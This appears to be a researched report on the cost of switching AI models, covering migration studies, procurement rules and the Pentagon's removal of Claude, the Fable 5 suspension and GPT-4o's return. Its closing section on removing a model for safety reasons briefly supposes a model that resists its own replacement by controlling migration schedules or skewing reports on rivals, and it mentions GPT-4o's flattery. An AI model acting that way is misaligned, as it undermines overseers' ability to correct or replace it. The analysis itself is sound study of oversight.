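Kim concludes that an existing layer makes the change smaller but no earlier. The claim about timing is well supported, since 70% of projects with a layer were late, compared with 72% of those without. The claim about size is doubtful, because the median change was 20 lines with a layer and 8 lines without one. Projects with a layer are probably more complicated to begin with and might have needed more than 20 lines otherwise, but the study doesn't compare projects of similar complexity.

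An abstraction layer also solves only the easiest part of the problem, which is sending requests to another model. The company still has to rewrite the prompt, retrain the adapter and tell staff which answers to check.

Developers can rent such a layer instead of building one. OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through a single connection, charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit. A company that buys $100,000 of credit a month pays $5,500 for easier switching and other services, such as protection from outages.

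The easiest remedy in Kim's study is a program that compares the model names in a project's code with the providers' retirement lists and gives a warning before the retirement date. Kim argues that this would have prevented most of the late migrations. Tests, by contrast, show whether the new model is good enough, but developers added a test or an evaluation line in only 11% of commits.

### Customers who use several providers

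An organisation that already uses a second provider should find it easier to leave the first. In an early analysis, Fradkin (2025) found that applications on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the share of companies on Microsoft's Azure cloud service using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But for most of those companies, a single model still accounted for over 90% of use, which looks more like experimenting than keeping a replacement ready. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at that time came from OpenAI, so a company using several models often still had only one provider.

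Customers on OpenRouter switched much faster. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market there at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. These customers had chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are hardly typical. Even there, each new Sonnet model from Anthropic drew usage mainly from earlier Sonnet models, much as Kim found on GitHub.

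Price differences suggest that customers stay with more expensive models for reasons besides the programming needed to switch. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet open models accounted for only about a quarter of use on OpenRouter in December 2025, although switching there requires almost no programming. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* attributes such premiums to reliability, integration and a wish to avoid migration costs. Test scores may also miss real differences in quality, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

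A large enough saving can outweigh the cost of switching. The same paper mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

Large companies seem to add providers more often than they replace them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), drawing on industry surveys, reports that 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%.

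Growth in spending can reconcile those figures. Suppose a company keeps spending $4 million a year with one provider and gives $3 million of new work to another. The first provider's share falls from 100% to 57%, although the company has replaced nothing. A new project has no prompts, adapters or habits tied to the first provider, so the company can choose freely. A provider's loss of market share is therefore poor evidence that its existing customers can leave cheaply.

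Individuals who type questions into a chat window have less to rebuild when they try another model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people and found that 82% had used at least two AI models in the previous six months and 53% had used three or more, though the respondents were unusually keen on technology.

### Public procurement rules

Governments can require protection against lock-in before they sign a contract, when they have the most bargaining power. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, to replace an earlier one. It tells agencies to pay attention to whether they can move their data and connect other systems, so that they don't become expensively dependent on one supplier. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra,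 agencies should also ask bidders for terms on knowledge transfer, licensing, clear prices and the portability of data and models.

The memorandum appears to remain in force. OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI policies, described it as current guidance in May 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which arranges many federal purchases, has since issued its own contract language for AI, ahead of formal rulemaking. The language was to take effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

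An agency changing suppliers benefits more from keeping its data than from keeping its fine-tuned model. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, and a supplier of closed models is unlikely to hand over that base model. The agency can use its training examples, test cases with approved answers and logs of past requests with any supplier's model. A contract could also require a year's notice before a model is retired and a period in which the old and new models run side by side. The agency could then compare them and, if it has lost its training examples, use the old model to generate new ones.

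## What happened when organisations and users had to change models

Most of the migrations in Kim's study were small, and many projects moved only because their model had shut down. Three bigger cases better illustrate the difficulty of leaving a model that people rely on. The US Defense Department removed Anthropic's Claude in 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use it. In June 2026, Anthropic had to disable its two newest models within hours of a government order. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back when users protested.

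### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

Claude was the first AI model to run on the Pentagon's classified networks and, until early 2026, the only one publicly known to do so. Staff used it to search and summarise large amounts of data, and many wrote software with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, with no direct connection to weapons (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*).

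In January 2026, the Pentagon's leaders realised how dependent they were on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. After a US raid captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, saw it as a possible threat to the military's access. Michael worried that Claude might refuse a request in the middle of an operation, when the military had no other model to use.

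Anthropic would not allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hegseth promised "a seamless transition".

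The department decided to stop using the model before it had tested the alternatives, so the case is better evidence of the cost of leaving a model than of how organisations choose a better one.

### What was quick and what was slow

Installing another model was the easy part of switching. A source close to Palantir called it simple, and Scientific American estimated that it would take minutes. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks.

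The work that department staff had built around Claude took longer to replace. Reuters reported in Air Force Times in March that Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as change the model. Developers expected to lose the agents they had created to sift through data, and some staff had already gone back to searching data by hand in Excel.

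People also had to learn how the new models fail. Staff who had used Claude for months knew which prompts worked badly and which answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that at first they would check for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The online shop described earlier had this problem with its billing emails, but an intelligence analyst who checks the wrong part of a report could do far more damage.

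Any replacement also had to pass strict security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

Some people didn't want to switch. One IT contractor told Reuters that the department's career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were delaying because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement before the deadline.

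Delay can be sensible when the order to move might be reversed. If moving costs $1 million and there is a 40% chance of a settlement that makes the move unnecessary, waiting saves $400,000 on average, minus any extra cost of rushing later. Staff who disliked the order therefore had a defensible reason to delay.

### The Pentagon's tests of rival models

The Pentagon began comparing replacements in early March. According to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, it asked 25 heavy AI users from five military commands around the world to try models including OpenAI's and Google's. It wanted to know which models they favoured and which best supported military operations.

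A senior official said that the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that varying the prompts between models helped to get the best results from each. This made the comparison fairer. But because the Pentagon ran the tests on a platform separate from Maven, the tests could show how the candidates handled a user's questions, but not whether Maven's workflows would still work with them.

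Twenty-five users is also a small group. If each chose between two equally good models, a split of 17 to 8 could easily happen by chance. One model would usually need at least 18 votes for the result to be statistically significant. The testers may have given the Pentagon much more detail than a vote, but the official declined to share any measurements or rankings.

The official also said the testers had resisted other models less than the Pentagon expected. That seems to contradict the Reuters report, but the official and Reuters could be describing different people. Someone can test a new chatbot without losing anything, but a developer who has built a dozen agents on Claude may lose months of work by switching.

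### The forecasts and the outcome

On 10 September, about two weeks after the six months ran out, Michael told reporters that the move was about 90% complete. He said that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, explains that the Pentagon had planned to finish removing them by the end of August but took longer because so many systems contained Claude. The summary gives the delay as about two months, although the dates suggest about five weeks. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS's *Face the Nation* that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude.

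| Forecast | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes (Scientific American) | Installing a different model | Plausible, but only a small part of the work |
| Six months (Trump's order) | Removing Claude from the Pentagon | About seven months |
| 12 to 18 months (Saunders) | Certifying a new system in place of an old one | The whole removal took about seven months |

Some press reports made the pessimistic forecasts sound broader than they were. According to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026), Pentagon users estimated that replacing Claude across the department's workflows could take up to 18 months. The article repeats much of the Reuters report, in which 18 months is the top of Saunders's range for certification alone, so its figure is probably not a separate estimate.

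Even so, the removal went faster than Saunders's figure would suggest. One likely reason is that only the model inside Maven changed, which is a smaller job than certifying a new system. The Pentagon also controls its own approvals and could put these ahead of others. An ordinary supplier waiting for the same approvals might not get that priority.

The seven months measure how long it took to stop using Claude, which can be less than the time needed to recover everything Claude did, because an organisation can meet a removal deadline by abandoning some of the work. If the Pentagon's developers never rebuilt some of their agents, that loss is part of the replacement cost, but the seven-month figure doesn't include it.

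Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Sankar said replacing Claude had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Neither is neutral, since Michael led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and Sankar also said that customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Comparing a new ChatGPT with whichever version of Claude the military had been running also wouldn't show what the Pentagon lost by not having access to newer Claude models.

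One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. But the official blamed the difference mostly on the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, which didn't let users build agents or connect a model to their email. A better model on that platform might not have saved much more time.

### Where the seven months went

Nobody has published a breakdown of the delay, but the dates give some idea of how long the technical work took. In late May The Star reported that the military still relied heavily on Claude in Maven. If Michael's "months ago" means at least two months before September, Palantir finished the switch between late May and early July, three to four months after the order. That is much longer than the minutes needed to install a model, but fast for rebuilding parts of a targeting system during a war with Iran. But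 the date depends on Michael's statement, and 정 lists Maven among the systems that had used Claude without saying when it stopped.

Preparation took some of that time. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The department also needed contracts. OpenAI and xAI agreed to classified work around the time of Trump's order, but the Pentagon didn't announce agreements with several other companies until May. A private company that already had accounts with three providers wouldn't need new contracts.

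The Marine Corps needed less time. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* cites an officer as saying that the Corps had decided by 20 March not to use Claude in Maven.

The courts affected the timetable less than the publicity might suggest, because neither of their two rulings required the Pentagon to keep Claude. On 27 August a federal judge struck down the blacklisting but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a separate case (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The lawsuits probably slowed the move away from Claude mainly by giving staff and contractors reason to hope they could go back to it.

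Michael now thinks it is a mistake to depend on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. Sankar said that the department uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that the people building each application choose between them. Having four contracts should make the next replacement cost less, provided that staff keep several of these models working in each application and that Maven's prompts suit more than one of them.

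### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's customers had no phase-out period in June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the company received a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees.

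The order didn't mention American users, but Anthropic cut off all its customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that some government-approved organisations had got Mythos 5 back the week before. Almost all of the wait was legal and political, because Anthropic still had both models.

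Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working throughout, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in its advice to clients. Customers could move to Opus 4.8 without a new contract, often by changing little more than the model's name. Fable 5 had been on general sale for only three days, so most customers had been using another model the week before and still had the prompts for it. As with OpenAI's rollback in April 2025, hardly anyone had had time to build much around the new model.

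A company that had used Fable 5 for two years would have been in a much worse position. After the shutdown, it would have had only its logs to compare a candidate replacement with. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but it couldn't give customers that notice because the government gave it none.

Greenberg Traurig advised companies to review how deeply they had built such models into their systems and how they would keep operating without them. Whether a ready substitute is worth paying for depends on the odds of losing the main model. Suppose a company loses $10,000 for each day without a working model and needs five days to adapt a substitute from scratch. If keeping a second model tuned and tested costs $6,800 a year, the price of the online shop's second replacement, the expense is justified if the yearly chance of a sudden shutdown is above about 14%. If the company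 loses $100,000 a day, the threshold falls to about 1.4%.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users the same day. GPT-4o was more than a year old, and GPT-5 did better on most tests of ability, but many users were upset and protested online under the slogan "keep4o". Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again, and within a week it was back in the menu for all of them.

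Altman wrote that some people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology. He admitted that OpenAI had made a mistake by suddenly withdrawing models that people depended on in their work, and promised plenty of notice if it ever had to withdraw GPT-4o. OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice when it announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February.

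Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the August protest and found two main reasons for it. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, much as the Pentagon's developers had with Claude. Others had formed a bond with it and described it as a companion. Lai also found that being denied a choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts can explain the anger, but not how common it was among ChatGPT's users, because they came from people who cared enough to protest.

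In January, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The share was higher among those who could choose it, because free users had no access to the model. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those with access. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Some of those who had loved GPT-4o in August may also have left, or got used to its successors, by January.

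Users' attachment to an old model counts as a loss caused by switching only if it reflects more than a difference in quality. GPT-4o had a warmer style than GPT-5. If people who had never used either model also preferred that style, GPT-4o was better for them in that respect, and an A/B test could have detected the difference. OpenAI treated part of the complaint as a difference in quality and gave users of later models more control over warmth and tone. But a user who misses a particular companion has lost something that a new user never had.

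A blind comparison of answers can't measure that loss, because the graders don't know which model they are reading and have no history with either. An A/B test could estimate it by including both new and existing users. If the candidate model raised satisfaction by five points among new users and lowered it by three among existing ones, the eight-point gap would be a rough measure of habit and attachment. It would probably be too high, since people who liked the old model's style were more likely to have stayed with it.

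The measurement also has to last long enough to show whether dissatisfaction fades. Annoyance at a new layout or tone may fade within weeks, but grief over a lost companion may last longer. A three-day test would record both as the same drop in satisfaction.

The protest also weakens the claim that an incumbent model has little influence over its own replacement. GPT-4o's users lobbied for it without being asked, and OpenAI kept the model in ChatGPT for another six months.

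### Removing a model for safety reasons

None of these organisations removed a model because it had been caught trying to cause harm. The Pentagon objected to the supplier's terms, and OpenAI was replacing an older product. The Fable 5 order comes closest, because Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around the model's safeguards, although the order contained no details.

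An organisation that discovers a dangerous fault has to choose between removing the model at once and phasing it out. Suppose the model causes expected harm of *h* per day at full use, and a gradual handover reduces its share of the work steadily to zero over *T* days. The harm during the handover is then *hT*/2. If immediate removal causes extra disruption costing *K*, the organisation saves money by removing the model at once only when

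*h* > 2*K*/*T*

With *K* at $2 million and *T* at 200 days, the organisation would tolerate expected harm of up to $20,000 a day. If two more years of model-specific work raise the cost of disruption to $6 million, it would tolerate $60,000 a day. Lock-in can therefore make an organisation accept more danger, even if it calculates correctly and everyone involved is honest. The public fares worse when the harm falls on outsiders, because the organisation may leave that harm out of its calculation.

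The Pentagon behaved roughly as this predicts. It called Anthropic a risk to national security but kept using Claude in a war for months. It could have switched Claude off in February, though more staff would have gone back to Excel and military operations might have slowed. It evidently thought that disruption was worse than the risk of keeping Claude for a while. The seven months therefore don't show how fast the Pentagon could remove a model that was doing obvious damage.

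This case may be a better guide to what happens when the danger is serious but disputed. The president gave the order, the Pentagon's leadership strongly supported it and there was a deadline, but some staff still stalled because they thought Claude was the best tool and expected the decision to be reversed. A safety team with weaker backing and only a suspicious test result would probably meet more resistance. But staff might cooperate more readily with a warning about a real fault than with an order many of them considered political.

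The Pentagon case also can't show how hard it would be to remove a model that had its own reasons to stay in place. There is no sign that Claude tried to influence the decision, and it would have had little opportunity to do so in the role Kahn described. A model that managed the migration schedule or reported on competing models' performance would have far more opportunity.

The June suspension shows that a provider can disable a closed model for every customer within hours. This is useful in an emergency, but it works only while the provider controls all the copies. Nobody can recall an open-weight model such as Nemotron from everyone who has downloaded it. A customer that chooses open weights to avoid a sudden shutdown therefore cannot rely on the provider to shut the model down if it proves dangerous.

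GPT-4o's return suggests that public pressure can bring back a model within days. OpenAI had withdrawn it for commercial reasons, and might have refused to restore it if the reason had been safety. But the people most attached to a model may also be the hardest to convince that it is harmful. Someone who loved GPT-4o's warmth might not mind a milder form of the flattery that led OpenAI to roll back its April 2025 update.

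A fallback also has to be free of the fault that prompted the switch. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.8 and other companies' models could have found the same software weakness as Fable 5. If so, customers who moved to Opus 4.8 kept their services running, but the danger that had worried the government remained. An organisation preparing for a safety problem would do better to keep a substitute from a different developer and test it for the same fault, since even models from different companies share many errors.
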